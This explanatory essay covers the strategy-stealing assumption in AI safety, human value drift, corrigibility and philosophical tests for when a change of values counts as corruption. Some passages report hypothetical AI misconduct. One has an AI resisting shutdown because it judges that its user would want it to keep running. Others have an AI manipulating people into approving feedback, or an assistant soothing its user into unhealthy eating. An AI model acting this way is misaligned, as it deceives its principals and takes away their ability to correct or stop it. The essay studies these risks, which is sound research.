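# Human value drift as a gap in the strategy-stealing assumption

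## The strategy-stealing argument

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea in AI safety research about competition between people and AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of influence. If the assumption holds, people do not need to settle what they ultimately want before the competition starts. They can have their own AI systems hold on to a share of the world's resources and decide later what to use them for.

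Human value drift, a change over time in what a person or society cares about, is one way this plan could fail. Even if the AI systems do their job and the share stays intact, the people they work for may change in the meantime through addictive media, surroundings shaped by AI, sudden power or direct modification of their minds. Some of these changes are ordinary growth, but others would leave the share serving values that its owners would once have rejected.

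Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave the idea its name in AI safety in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) and listed eleven ways it could fail. He was asking how people whose AI systems work for them would fare against AI systems that work for nobody. The principal is the person or group an AI system acts for. Intent alignment, as Christiano defined it in a 2021 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, means that an AI is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The definition covers only motive, so an assistant that books a hotel in the wrong city because it misheard the name is still aligned, and so is an assistant whose principal wants something foolish. The definition also doesn't require the principal's wants to stay the same over time. Flexible influence means money, power and other resources whose use the principal can decide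 later.

### Where the name comes from

John Nash used the original strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s to show that the first player can always win at Hex. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would also win. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have a winning strategy.

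The proof does not show what the winning strategy is. It works only if the game is symmetric, so that each player could make the other's moves with the same results, and if an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. Chess does not meet the second condition, because being forced to move can lose the game.

In Christiano's looser version, nobody literally copies another player's moves. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, worried in the comments that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy too obscure for the aligned AI to observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI doesn't need to watch its rival, because it can use whatever procedure the rival used to find the strategy.

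### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources eventually go to things humans like, at least in expectation. The argument for this hope is short:

1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources.
2. Assume that each group acquires influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does.
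3. There are now 100 competitors with equal resources and equal ability, so by symmetry each should expect the same share of long-run influence.
4. The 99 human groups together should therefore expect 99% of it.

The second step is the only difficult one, and it relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. The groups might even do better than 99%. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a summary of the post that they could cooperate to shut the unaligned AI down.

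Christiano's case for step two starts from what present decisions can affect. The long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are physically possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has. What is physically possible depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can change yet. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but human decisions shift the timetable by decades, while astronomical events unfold over billions of years. So unless people cause their own extinction, what they do now mainly changes the relative influence of different preferences. Today preferences get much of their influence from the resources their holders control, and gathering resources is about the easiest kind of strategy to imitate. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and use the profits for different goals.

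Other strategies transfer less well. A group can gain by working mainly with people who share its values, but a minority gains less from copying this tactic than a majority does. Christiano also imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre favours one set of values and has no counterpart for the others. He concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but he treats it as a plausible default and looks for cases where it fails.

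### What the coalition theorem proves

A proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* supports the symmetry step. Taylor studied games in which $n$ players each choose an action and then receive shares of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". They may also depend on some unknown fact about the world, written $X$. The games are symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions they swap shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, and its policy gives the probability of each combination of actions they might choose.

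Taylor's second theorem holds for any whole number $k$ greater than 1. It states that if a coalition contains at least $\frac{k-1}{k}$ of the players, and the other players' policies are given, the coalition has a policy that earns at least $\frac{k-1}{k}$ of the shares in expectation, whatever $X$ turns out to be.

With $k = 100$ this is the 99-to-1 case. The large coalition splits into 99 sub-coalitions, each as big as the opposition, and each independently draws its actions from the opposition's own policy. All 100 blocks are interchangeable, so they have equal expected shares. The shares sum to 1, so the opposition's expected share is at most one hundredth. The coalition doesn't need a view about $X$, because if the opposition's policy suits the actual world, the sub-coalitions' copies of it do too.

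The theorem guarantees a large coalition a share roughly proportional to its size, with no bonus for being large, and the share is exactly proportional only at certain sizes. A reader of Taylor's post noted that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the prize, which is all the theorem guarantees it (the case $k = 2$).

Small coalitions have no comparable guarantee. Taylor's other theorem describes a game in which each player picks a number and the prize goes to those who picked the same number as the majority. If there are enough numbers to choose from, a majority coalition can win nearly the whole prize by secretly choosing its number at random. So the argument protects humans only if they begin with most of the resources. Shah found that starting point hard to picture. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve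 alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he expected the AI to end up with most of the resources in those scenarios.

The real world differs from these games in several ways. A war can destroy part of the prize, so the total is not fixed. Humans and AI systems differ in what can hurt them, so the game is not fully symmetric. Real competitors also hide their policies. Taylor also pointed out that the best way to gather resources depends on one's location, so copying the action of a rival in a different location makes little sense. The coalition has to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor did not think it obvious how to infer that from the rival's behaviour. The theorem is best taken as showing that the 99-to-1 reasoning is valid given its premises, not as evidence that those premises describe a world with advanced AI.

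### Why the influence has to be flexible

An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal, has a fixed goal from the start. Christiano included the word "flexible" in his definition because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. If people could compete only by committing to a fixed goal at the outset, they would have to either fall behind or act on an answer they had not thought through. Flexible influence lets them compete now and choose their goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes a utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer who behave identically in every contest and differ only in what they build at the end.

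Wei Dai doubted that an aligned AI could plan as an unaligned AI does, by working backwards from a definite goal, because the aligned AI has no such goal. Christiano replied that even an AI that understood nothing about its principal's values could look for strategies that are useful for a wide range of long-term goals, and would do at least as well as those strategies allow. Wei Dai responded with an analogy to chess. A person playing a superhuman program can see that the program is getting into better positions, but can only use this knowledge by handing every decision to a program of their own that plays directly to win.

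The chess example seems right for contests in which a resource's value depends on a plan too intricate for the principal to follow. The value of money and energy depends less on any particular plan, since nearly any plan can use them. How much the objection matters depends on how much of the competition is over resources like these, and neither side had a way to measure that.

Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed partly over the meaning of "wants". Wei Dai had taken Christiano to mean elicited preferences, which are what a person says or shows they want now. Christiano meant preferences on reflection, roughly what the person would want after thinking well, with enough time and information. An AI aligned in this sense gathers resources whose value its principal cannot yet see, because the principal would approve on reflection. Christiano also acknowledged that no particular process of reflection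 is sure to give the right answer, since a person might come out of it selfish and opposed to what they care about today.

### Two claims under one name

Wei Dai also noticed that people, himself included, were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim, which is the one in the definition, is that humans can capture about as much flexible influence as a similarly sized unaligned AI. The stronger claim adds that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Christiano had said he wanted to be able to write sentences like "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome", which depend on the stronger claim.

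The narrow claim can be true without the outcome being acceptable. If the 99 human groups still held 99% of all influence after three centuries, as the argument predicts, the claim would be true even if their members had come to care about nothing except an endless supply of machine-made entertainment. Neither Taylor's theorem nor the definition of intent alignment can determine whether that outcome is acceptable. In the interview with Filan, Christiano asked, "Are we happy with the people we become?" and treated this kind of change in values as a danger separate from misalignment.

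Like value drift, timing can make one of the two claims true and the other false. This was Wei Dai's own example. Some highly consequential decisions may have to be made early, as measured by how much computation a civilization has done rather than by the date. A group that spent its computation racing for resources could then win its full share but find that it had put off the decisions that mattered most.

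### Eleven ways to fail

Most of Christiano's post lists reasons why the assumption might be false. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted these reasons into three groups. In the first, some goals make it easier to gain influence than others do. In the second, the players' payoffs don't add up to a fixed total, contrary to Taylor's unit-sum condition. In the third, humans want things besides long-run influence and give up some influence to get them. Several of the reasons belong to more than one group.

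| Failure | How the other side gains | Finnveden's group |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AI but cannot get it to pursue what they want | Easier goals |
| Drift over generations | Later generations replace the values of earlier ones | None |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some aims are easier to build than institutions with others | Easier goals |
| Human fragility | Threats such as an engineered plague hurt only those who need living humans | Easier goals; other wants |
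| Persuasion as fragility | A rival redirects an aligned AI by changing its principal's mind | Easier goals; other wants |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue for | Easier goals; other wants |
| Bargaining | A threat to destroy value extracts concessions | No fixed total |
| Recklessness | One side accepts risks of extinction that the other will not | No fixed total |
| Coordination | Groups unite more readily around simple goals | Easier goals |
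| Simulations | Unclear: some civilizations may exist inside simulations, which could change which strategies work best | None |
| Preferences about other things | People spend on the present, or refuse ugly methods | Other wants |

Alignment heads the list because Christiano considers it the most important failure. If every capable AI inevitably pursued paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who values paperclips and useless to anyone else. Milder versions are more plausible. Carlsmith mentions that training an AI to pursue clicks may be easier than training it to pursue goodness, because clicks are easier to measure. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) proposes measuring such an imbalance by training a system for each goal in a set, scoring each result by how high it ranks among the possible results for that goal, and computing the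 standard deviation of the scores. A small standard deviation means that the training method serves all the goals about equally well.

Christiano lists eleven exceptions to the assumption and does not think it is really true, but he considers it "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". If alignment is solved, he expects most of the remaining advantages to be small or to have some remedy. For example, he expects institutions to remain weaker than the humans in them for some time, so he worries about them less than about AI. He also thinks that people could, in an emergency, go into cold storage and wake up after the danger had passed, which would make threats against human life less effective.

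His readers were less convinced. In a poll attached to the post, 23 people gave their probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. The median answer was 28%, and only four people went above 50%. Finnveden put it at 21%. The respondents were not a representative sample, but they had at least encountered the argument. Six years later, Carlsmith thought that the assumption "may well be false in important ways". He was most troubled by the case of agents that value only expansion, and so would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not copy that strategy without destroying what they wanted to use.

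Four of the eleven failures directly concern human values: drift over generations, the two about persuasion, and preferences about things other than the long run. Finnveden puts both kinds of persuasion partly under "other wants", because people want to stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane. A principal who stayed in a sealed room until the competition ended would be very hard to persuade of anything, but few people would accept that. Those who live an ordinary life while an AI looks after their share therefore remain exposed to persuasion. The persuasion failures also fall partly under "easier goals", because a paperclip maximizer does not have to keep consulting a human who might change their mind.

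The scheme leaves out drift over generations, probably because Finnveden was sorting ways for humans to lose the contest for influence. A society whose values drift may keep all its influence and use it differently. Trying to prevent drift can still put people at a disadvantage in the contest. Carlsmith's list of failures includes value systems that care less about drift, since an agent content to let its successors want whatever they like keeps the resources that a more careful agent spends on preserving its values.

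## Why keeping influence does not keep the values it was meant to serve

People can win their full share of influence and still lose most of what they wanted it for. It takes four steps:

1. An AI gathers resources for its principal and holds on to them as well as any rival could.
2. The principal puts off deciding what the resources are for, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.
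3. During the wait, the principal's values change in ways they would have rejected at the start, even after careful thought.
4. The principal decides, and the AI uses the resources for the values the principal has by then.

The AI never disobeys. The same thing could happen with a human trustee who invests a boy's inheritance honestly for twenty years, keeps her accounts in order and fulfills every promise she made. She hands the money over on the agreed birthday, but by then he has joined a cult, and the money goes to the cult.

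Christiano's description of a well-behaved AI contains every step except the third. In the comments on his strategy-stealing post, he told Wei Dai that estimating a user's values and then optimizing for the estimate seems much worse than pursuing what the user wants. He wrote that one natural way to do the latter is to build a strong position first and "ask the user later". This is cautious, since an AI that acts early on a wrong guess about human values may do irreversible harm. But the user's answer will depend on what has happened to them in the meantime.

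Blocking any of the last three steps would close the gap, though each option has a drawback. People could decide now, but they would be acting on views they have not thought through. They could shield themselves from whatever might change them, but they would have to give up much of ordinary life. Or the AI could refuse to follow a principal whose values have gone wrong. This conflicts with corrigibility, which people also want from AI. A corrigible AI lets its principal correct, redirect or shut it down, and helps them do so. It is supposed to accept new instructions, and it may have trouble telling whether the principal giving them has become wiser or been corrupted.

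### A multiplication model

A small model shows how much can be lost this way. It is only an illustration: none of the writers discussed here proposed it, and its numbers are invented. Let $s$ be the principal's share of long-run influence, and let $r$ be the fraction of that influence's worth that survives drift. The value kept is then

$$V = s \times r.$$

The standard for worth is the principal's original preferences on reflection, with the reflection starting from who they were at the outset. A value of $r = 1$ means that the influence does as much good by that standard as it would have done if the thinking had gone well. The principal can still change their mind, and giving up a prejudice during the wait does not lower $r$.

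Without drift, a 99% share of influence keeps 99% of the value. If drift halves the value of that share, the principal keeps only $0.99 \times 0.5 = 49.5\%$. The principal would have done equally well by losing half of that share to a paperclip maximizer without drifting. A count of who controls what would include the loss to the paperclip maximizer but miss the loss from drift.

Drift can also be slow. If a fraction $d$ of the remaining worth disappears in each period, then after $n$ periods

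$$V = s(1-d)^n.$$

A 99% share that shrinks by 2% per period falls to about 49% after 35 periods. If a period is one human generation, that takes about a thousand years. Wei Dai quotes an earlier proposal in which Christiano described a related arrangement as an interim one, to end before people reach most of the universe's resources, "say within 1000 years". The result depends heavily on the rate of loss, which nobody knows. At 0.5% per generation, 83% would be left, and at 10%, between 2% and 3% would be left.

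In the model, whether a group should prioritize gaining influence or raising $r$ depends on how much influence it already holds. If a group holds 99% of the world's influence and $r$ has fallen to one half, winning the last 1% adds half a percentage point of value, while raising $r$ by one point adds almost a full point. A group with the same $r$ but a tenth of the world's influence gains more from an extra point of influence than from an extra point of $r$, so it should put more into competing.

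The two factors are not independent, because people whose values change may stop guarding their share. Christiano told Wei Dai he was especially worried that some people would hand over what they own to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". The fraction $r$ can also be negative if the principal comes to want things their earlier self would have considered worse than nothing.

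The model's largest omission is that there are many principals, whose values need not drift together. Suppose that half of the human groups come to care only about machine-made entertainment and the other half do not drift. Adding up the shares again gives 49.5%. But the groups that want entertainment may need only some data centres and have little use for distant galaxies, so the other groups could buy their claims to those galaxies cheaply and recover most of what the model counts as lost.

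Bargaining could also make things worse. Christiano doubts that powerful agents would each keep to their own slice of the universe, since they may care what happens in the other slices. In one of his examples, agents with 1% of the influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. He expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient agreements eventually, though Wei Dai thought coordination might stay hard, especially at cosmic scale. Trade would help most if some groups keep their original values while others come to want different things, and very little if everyone drifts the same way at once.

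### A stored goal and a living person

An unaligned AI with a fixed goal does not face this problem. It has no reason to delay choosing a goal, so there is no waiting period in which the goal could go wrong, and it has a strong reason to protect the goal it has. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) quotes the standard argument for this, computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's claim that almost all systems will protect their utility functions (the formal statements of what they are trying to maximize) from modification. A machine whose goal is more paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if its goal changes. It can keep copies of its goal and check itself against them.

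An aligned AI may have nothing comparable to copy. In Christiano's example, the AI defines its values as "whatever Paul wants", where Paul is Christiano himself. This definition refers to Paul but contains no information about what he wants. Christiano remarks that such a phrase is a simple description of human values only for someone who has access to the human. An AI that relies on it therefore has to keep a particular person alive and able to answer questions. It cannot store a written account of Paul's values instead, because he is not yet able to write one, which is why he is waiting.

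Steven Byrnes (2026) draws the same contrast in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. For an AI that wants paperclips, avoiding manipulation is trivial, because any change to its goal is bad by its present goal. Humans do not really know what they want for the long-term future and are still finding out. When they object to manipulation, they are expressing a preference about how they find out, which Byrnes thinks is hard to pin down. A rule against all change would protect the paperclip maximizer perfectly, but a human who put off a decision in the hope of changing their mind for the better would then have no reason to wait.

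The contrast with humans is less sharp for real machines than for the imaginary paperclip maximizer. Christiano points out that values implemented in machines depend on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater liability than human dependence on ecosystems. He also suspects that powerful AI systems will typically have preferences about their own goals, as humans do, rather than simply guarding whatever goal they have. An unaligned AI of that sort might drift too, but it could still choose to stop drifting, while people who are waiting to learn what they want can't stop their values from changing without ending that wait.

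### Persuasion as a weapon and as an advantage

A rival can exploit a living principal by changing what that person wants. Christiano calls this "persuasion as fragility", by analogy with physical threats such as an engineered plague. If the rival can persuade Paul, it gains the use of all the resources Paul's AI has gathered without having to beat Paul's AI in a contest for them. Paul's AI cannot do the same to a machine that consults nobody.

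Paul could cut himself off from other people, but Christiano expects people to find giving up human contact much harder than avoiding dangers such as a plague. He attributes this difficulty to the fact that humans both hold the values the plan is meant to preserve and are among the things those values are about. Most people would consider a century of isolation harmful to them, even if it kept their values intact.

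Persuasion can also do damage when nobody has an unaligned AI, because some values may be easier to argue for than others. In Christiano's example, it is easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to pursue something subtler. People who hold the simple ideology can then win converts by persuasion, and people with subtler values cannot copy the strategy, however good their AI systems are. Christiano calls this failure asymmetric persuasion and credits Wei Dai with emphasizing it. He considers it more important in the end than persuasion as fragility because it applies before anyone has powerful AI.

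Christiano endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, so he does not regard all persuasion as a loss. He has some sympathy for future people who reach strange conclusions through increasingly sophisticated arguments, because he partly reached his own views that way. He loses that sympathy when the method no longer resembles ordinary thinking. If a brute-force search over possible arguments found one that could convert someone to maximizing complexity, he would not conclude that the conversion was probably fine. Where to draw the line between these cases is a separate and disputed question.

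Asymmetric persuasion matters for the multiplication model because it pushes everyone in the same direction. If 99 groups drifted at random, they would probably end up wanting different things, and some might hardly change, so they could still trade. But if one ideology is easier to argue for than all the others, more and more of the groups end up holding it, leaving few of the original values for anyone to bargain for.

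### Letting the reflective self judge

Christiano has a reply that would stop the sequence if it worked. He holds that an aligned AI serves its principal's preferences on reflection, and that these include preferences about how the AI treats the principal. In *Corrigibility* he says he would like his AI systems to help him find out whether he built the right AI, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify his preferences, and remain in effective control of his resources. He expects to get this from "act-based agents", which consider a person's short-term preferences, including the preference that the AI be corrigible. When its overseer presses the off button, such an agent switches off because the overseer wants it to.

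Two years later, in the exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano added that the list makes sense only if the preferences are preferences on reflection. A person with a very capable AI often can't tell whether they are still in control, so their report is a poor guide. The AI should go by what the person would count as remaining in control if they understood the situation and had thought it over. Suppose a stream of AI-made entertainment is weakening Paul's judgment. Paul may report that he has never felt better, but on reflection he would presumably call this a loss of control. An AI that serves his reflective preferences would therefore warn him or change the stream.

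This seems a good answer to the crude cases. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an AI does not need a very accurate model of a person to know that they dislike being lied to, and that an AI considering an action precisely because it is manipulative should find it easy to predict that the person would object. This is plausible for deliberate manipulation by the principal's own AI, but less so for drift that comes as a side effect. An AI that recommends entertainment because Paul enjoys it has not chosen it for its effect on his values, and it may be years before anybody could say what that effect was.

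Christiano also argues that corrigibility corrects its own errors. A corrigible AI that has slightly misunderstood its overseer can still predict that the overseer would want the misunderstanding reduced, so it helps to reduce it and builds successors that do the same. He describes a broad basin of attraction, a region of possible AI designs from which errors tend to shrink. But this process brings the AI closer to the overseer's values without keeping those values fixed, so if they drift, a corrigible AI that tracks them will drift too. Christiano does say that corrigibility protects against value drift, but he means drift in the AI systems as people combine them into more powerful ones.

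Wei Dai objected to the reply on different grounds, arguing that a human user makes many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. In his view, an AI that defers to those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's true goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, and unaligned AI systems will take advantage. He saw a fundamental tension between respecting the user's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long term. Value drift makes this tension worse because the user is then wrong about ends as well as means.

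Christiano answered that by "short-term preferences" he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings described much less ambitious AIs. One kind took whatever action the user would most approve of, another imitated what the user would tell it to do, and a third learned small subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. None of these would carry out a strategy too subtle for its user. It looked to Wei Dai as if Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

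Christiano said that those three designs were candidates for one stage of a training process and were never meant to be more capable than their overseer. The AI that people would actually deploy learns from an even smarter AI, whose judgments about resources reflect everything that unaligned systems know about which ones will be useful.

### Six meanings of "short-term"

Another commenter, Issa Rice, also found the discussion confusing and listed six ways a preference can be "short" or "long". Christiano then said which of them he meant.

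| What varies | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About the near future | About the far future | Short |
| How the AI chooses | It estimates the value of the next action | It optimizes the future towards a goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person wants today | What they would want after much thought | Long |
| Search | A limited search that misses interesting consequences | A search that finds them | Separate: how good the AI is at optimizing |
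| Reference | "What Paul wants", under that description (*de dicto*) | The particular things Paul wants (*de re*) | Separate: either is possible |
| Explanation | The person can understand the reasons for an action | The person can only evaluate the reasons, using AI assistants | Neither |

Much of the disagreement came from the rows on reflection and explanation. Wei Dai had taken Christiano to mean what the user wants today, and had also assumed that the user must be able to understand the reasons for whatever the AI does. He pointed out that an AI limited in that way could not match a superhuman strategy, but Christiano's version has no such limit. Christiano also admitted that in one older post he had written "narrow" where he now meant "short-term". Wei Dai later recorded the distinction in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, named after iterated distillation and amplification,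 Christiano's proposed training process.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected to the row on time. He said that people, on reflection, do like the taste of junk food and avoid it only because of longer-term concerns. An AI that served only their preferences about the near future would therefore conclude that they want it, and would also supply any addictive product they enjoyed. Christiano said this was a misunderstanding, because he ranks events in the near future partly by their later consequences. The short-term preferences he usually has in mind concern control, knowledge and resources.

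The row on reference bears most directly on drift, though it got the least attention and Rice wasn't sure that it differed from the others. An AI that serves whatever Paul currently wants will follow him when his values change, but one that serves the particular things he wanted in 2026 will still be serving them in 2060, whether or not he still cares about them.

Adding "on reflection" does not settle which of these the AI should do, because Paul could reflect in either year and might reach different conclusions. The AI would still need to know which year's reflection to follow. Sometimes the difference would be small. For example, a man who has become addicted to a game may still conclude, on calm reflection, that he should stop, because the addiction has not changed his standards for judging his life. But if a man's new beliefs include new ideas about what counts as a good reason, years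 of reflection may leave him more convinced of them.

### Which wants the AI should serve

The gap is widest if the AI acts on what its principal says they want at the time, because nothing then stops it from using the resources to serve the drifted values.

An AI guided by its principal's future approval may have a reason to cause the drift itself. In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), Demski imagines an AI that fully endorses whatever its future self will believe after further training by humans. One advantage is that if the humans are going to conclude that some behaviour is wrong, the AI can predict this and avoid the behaviour now. But it may also manipulate people into giving feedback that approves of the manipulation. Demski attributes this to the AI treating all feedback as legitimate. He wants it to learn which feedback to trust, and to disregard conclusions it could reach only by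 manipulating people or seizing control of its own training.

Demski's proposal relies on a definition of legitimacy to close the gap, and he expects that definition to be about as complicated as human values. He lists dozens of features that might make reasoning trustworthy, from logical validity to the absence of any agenda, and concedes that ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing some "can easily be catastrophic". The feedback must also actually be legitimate most of the time, so his AI depends on humans whose values have not already drifted for reasons unrelated to the AI.

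The principal could instead judge plans before they take effect. Byrnes (2026) examines this idea, which he takes from Christiano and Demski, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. A brainwashed supervisor would approve of the plan to brainwash them, but the AI asks the supervisor beforehand, when they hate the plan. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. No human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans involved, so the AI needs a learned imitation of the human, whose judgments may diverge from the human's own. The imitation also has only the human's knowledge, so it can't evaluate a plan that relies on physics the human has never heard of.

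Asking the present supervisor protects against sudden changes better than slow ones. Each year's Paul might approve a small shift that seems harmless to him, and after 35 such approvals half of the original worth could be gone, as in the model. Always consulting an imitation of Paul as he was at the start could avoid this, but the imitation would never learn anything, and nothing would correct it if it was wrong about what is good.

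The standard used in the model, the original principal's preferences on reflection, closes the gap most completely, because by definition these preferences do not change when the living principal drifts. But someone has to work out what they are, and if the principal has drifted, it will have to be the AI. Wei Dai pointed out that this adds a lot to what the AI must learn. Even if it is easy to learn that people want a corrigible AI, the AI could learn the wrong way to reflect and conclude that its user, on reflection, does not want one. It could also model the user's mind incorrectly and start the reflection from the wrong place. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, without a clear definition of what that is, and said this "seems like the main way that you are going to fail". Byrnes is unsure that such preferences exist at all. He asks whether ideal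 reflection has a definite result, and whether a person with unlimited time to think would go mad.

Wei Dai used the example of an off-switch to raise a further drawback of AI that serves its user's preferences on reflection. Corrigibility, in its original sense, was supposed to guarantee that someone could turn the AI off. But this kind of AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and resist. Christiano first answered that an AI that understands people well enough to follow this debate should be right on average if it decides not to defer. But he also wrote that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, even against their preferences on reflection, because the AI could have made a mistake.

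Making an AI corrigible would be a sensible precaution against faults, but it gives the final decision back to whoever controls the AI at the time. Christiano noted that "corrigible" is short for "corrigible by X", where X could be a particular physical human. He had no strong view about whether X should be the user or some other standard, such as a hypothetical, more secure version of the user. If X is the physical user, a user whose values have drifted can still redirect everything the AI has saved. If X is the hypothetical version, the AI may have to refuse the actual user's orders, and the user would have trouble telling it apart from an AI that has got their values wrong.

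## When a change of values counts as corruption

An heir who gives his inheritance to a cult has lost something only if the cult's values are worse than his old ones, and he would deny that they are. The multiplication model's standard for such changes was what the original person would want on reflection. Other possible standards are the approval of the earlier self, the approval of the later self, the quality of the process that caused the change, and moral truth. Brainwashing counts as corruption under most of these standards, but they give different results for more ordinary changes.

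The philosopher Derek Parfit described a good test case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

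The wife is in much the same position as an AI holding resources for a principal whose values have changed. If she obeys her husband, the land stays with a man his younger self would have despised, but refusing means overruling a sane adult about his own property.

### Approval before and after

The change is corruption by the young man's standard. The best argument for using his standard is that wealth, flattery or a clever AI may alter what he thinks at fifty, but can't alter what he thought at twenty-five. Parfit adds that the wife may feel bound by her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from it.

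The main difficulty is that the young man may be wrong, and nothing he learns later can count. Parfit also imagines someone who, when young, wanted most of all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. Decades on, he has no interest in poetry, and it would be odd to insist that he write poems anyway. It is also unclear which earlier self should have authority, since the socialist of twenty-five replaced a boy of twelve who may have looked forward to owning the estates.

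L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another reason to distrust a verdict reached in advance. People can learn what some experiences are like, such as having a first child, only by having them. These experiences can also change what people care about most. Someone who has never had a child therefore cannot reliably judge a parent's life by imagining it, and the preferences they would use to judge it may change once they have one. Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience rationally if they value finding out who they will become. A person who chooses for this reason has approved of changing without approving of any particular result.

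The middle-aged nobleman remembers being a socialist and has also run an estate, so his approval of his new values might reflect experience that the young man lacked. But successful manipulation produces approval too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, which its developers trained to maximize her future satisfaction, finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

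Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise in which a person chooses by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the young nobleman rates giving the land away at +10 and the older one rates it at −6, while both rate keeping it at 0. Giving it away then scores higher if the young man's weight is above three eighths. If every year carries equal weight and he spends five years as a socialist and thirty as a landowner, the young man's weight is only one seventh, so the family keeps the land.

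Pettigrew doesn't fix a single set of weights for past, present and future selves, and he argues that people owe something to past selves whose sacrifices benefited them. For value drift, the larger problem is that an AI can affect which future selves exist. If an assistant manipulates Alice into changing her values early on, and she is content with the new values for forty years, equal weighting lets her later selves outweigh the self who was manipulated.

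### Approval on reflection

An idealised version of the person might judge a change of values better than any actual version. The strongest argument for this standard is that it allows for growth but still condemns some changes that people come to like. It also separates changes in belief from changes in what a person would value given the same beliefs. If the nobleman abandoned his plan because he learned that a similar transfer had led to famine, his younger self might have done the same with that information. The change would not be corruption, even though he had sworn never to change his mind.

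As with an AI that serves its principal's preferences on reflection, the main difficulty is choosing where the reflection starts. Starting with the young man restores much of the earlier self's authority, while starting with the older man lets corrupted values determine the answer. Nobody knows how often people who start from different values would converge.

### How the change came about

People often judge a change of values by its cause. They respect a man who changes his religion after years of study, and worry about one who does so after a month of sleep deprivation in a locked compound, even if both end up with the same beliefs. People can use this standard to fault a change without settling which values are better.

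Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines one suspect way that preferences change. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that they adjust to what is available through a process the person neither controls nor notices. He contrasts them with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want what he can have. The Stoic tends to think better of the options within reach, rather than worse of the others as the fox does.

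Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking whether the change would reverse. Someone who prefers the country, moves to the city and comes to prefer the city may just be adapting. If they would prefer the country again as soon as they moved back, they have probably not learned much about either place. Similarly, if the nobleman would become a socialist again after losing his estates, his new politics probably came from being rich. If he changed his mind because of a famine, losing the land should make no difference.

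Judging a change of values by the process behind it is hard mainly because someone has to say which processes are good, and people with different values will list different ones. Such a list can also get long, as in Demski's attempt to define legitimate reasoning, which has dozens of features. A bad process can also produce a good result. If a landowner becomes kinder to his peasants after a blow to the head, few people would want a doctor to reverse the change. The fact that a process could easily have gone differently is also not enough to make the change corruption. Every value a person holds has causes that could have gone differently, so someone who discarded all such values would have none left.

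### Moral truth

If some moral claims are true, corruption could mean moving away from the truth. A landowner who came to see serfdom as wrong would have improved, whatever caused the change and whether or not his earlier self approved. Moral truth is the only one of these standards by which a person could be wrong before the change, after it and on careful reflection. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that sadists have preferences too, and find it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences.

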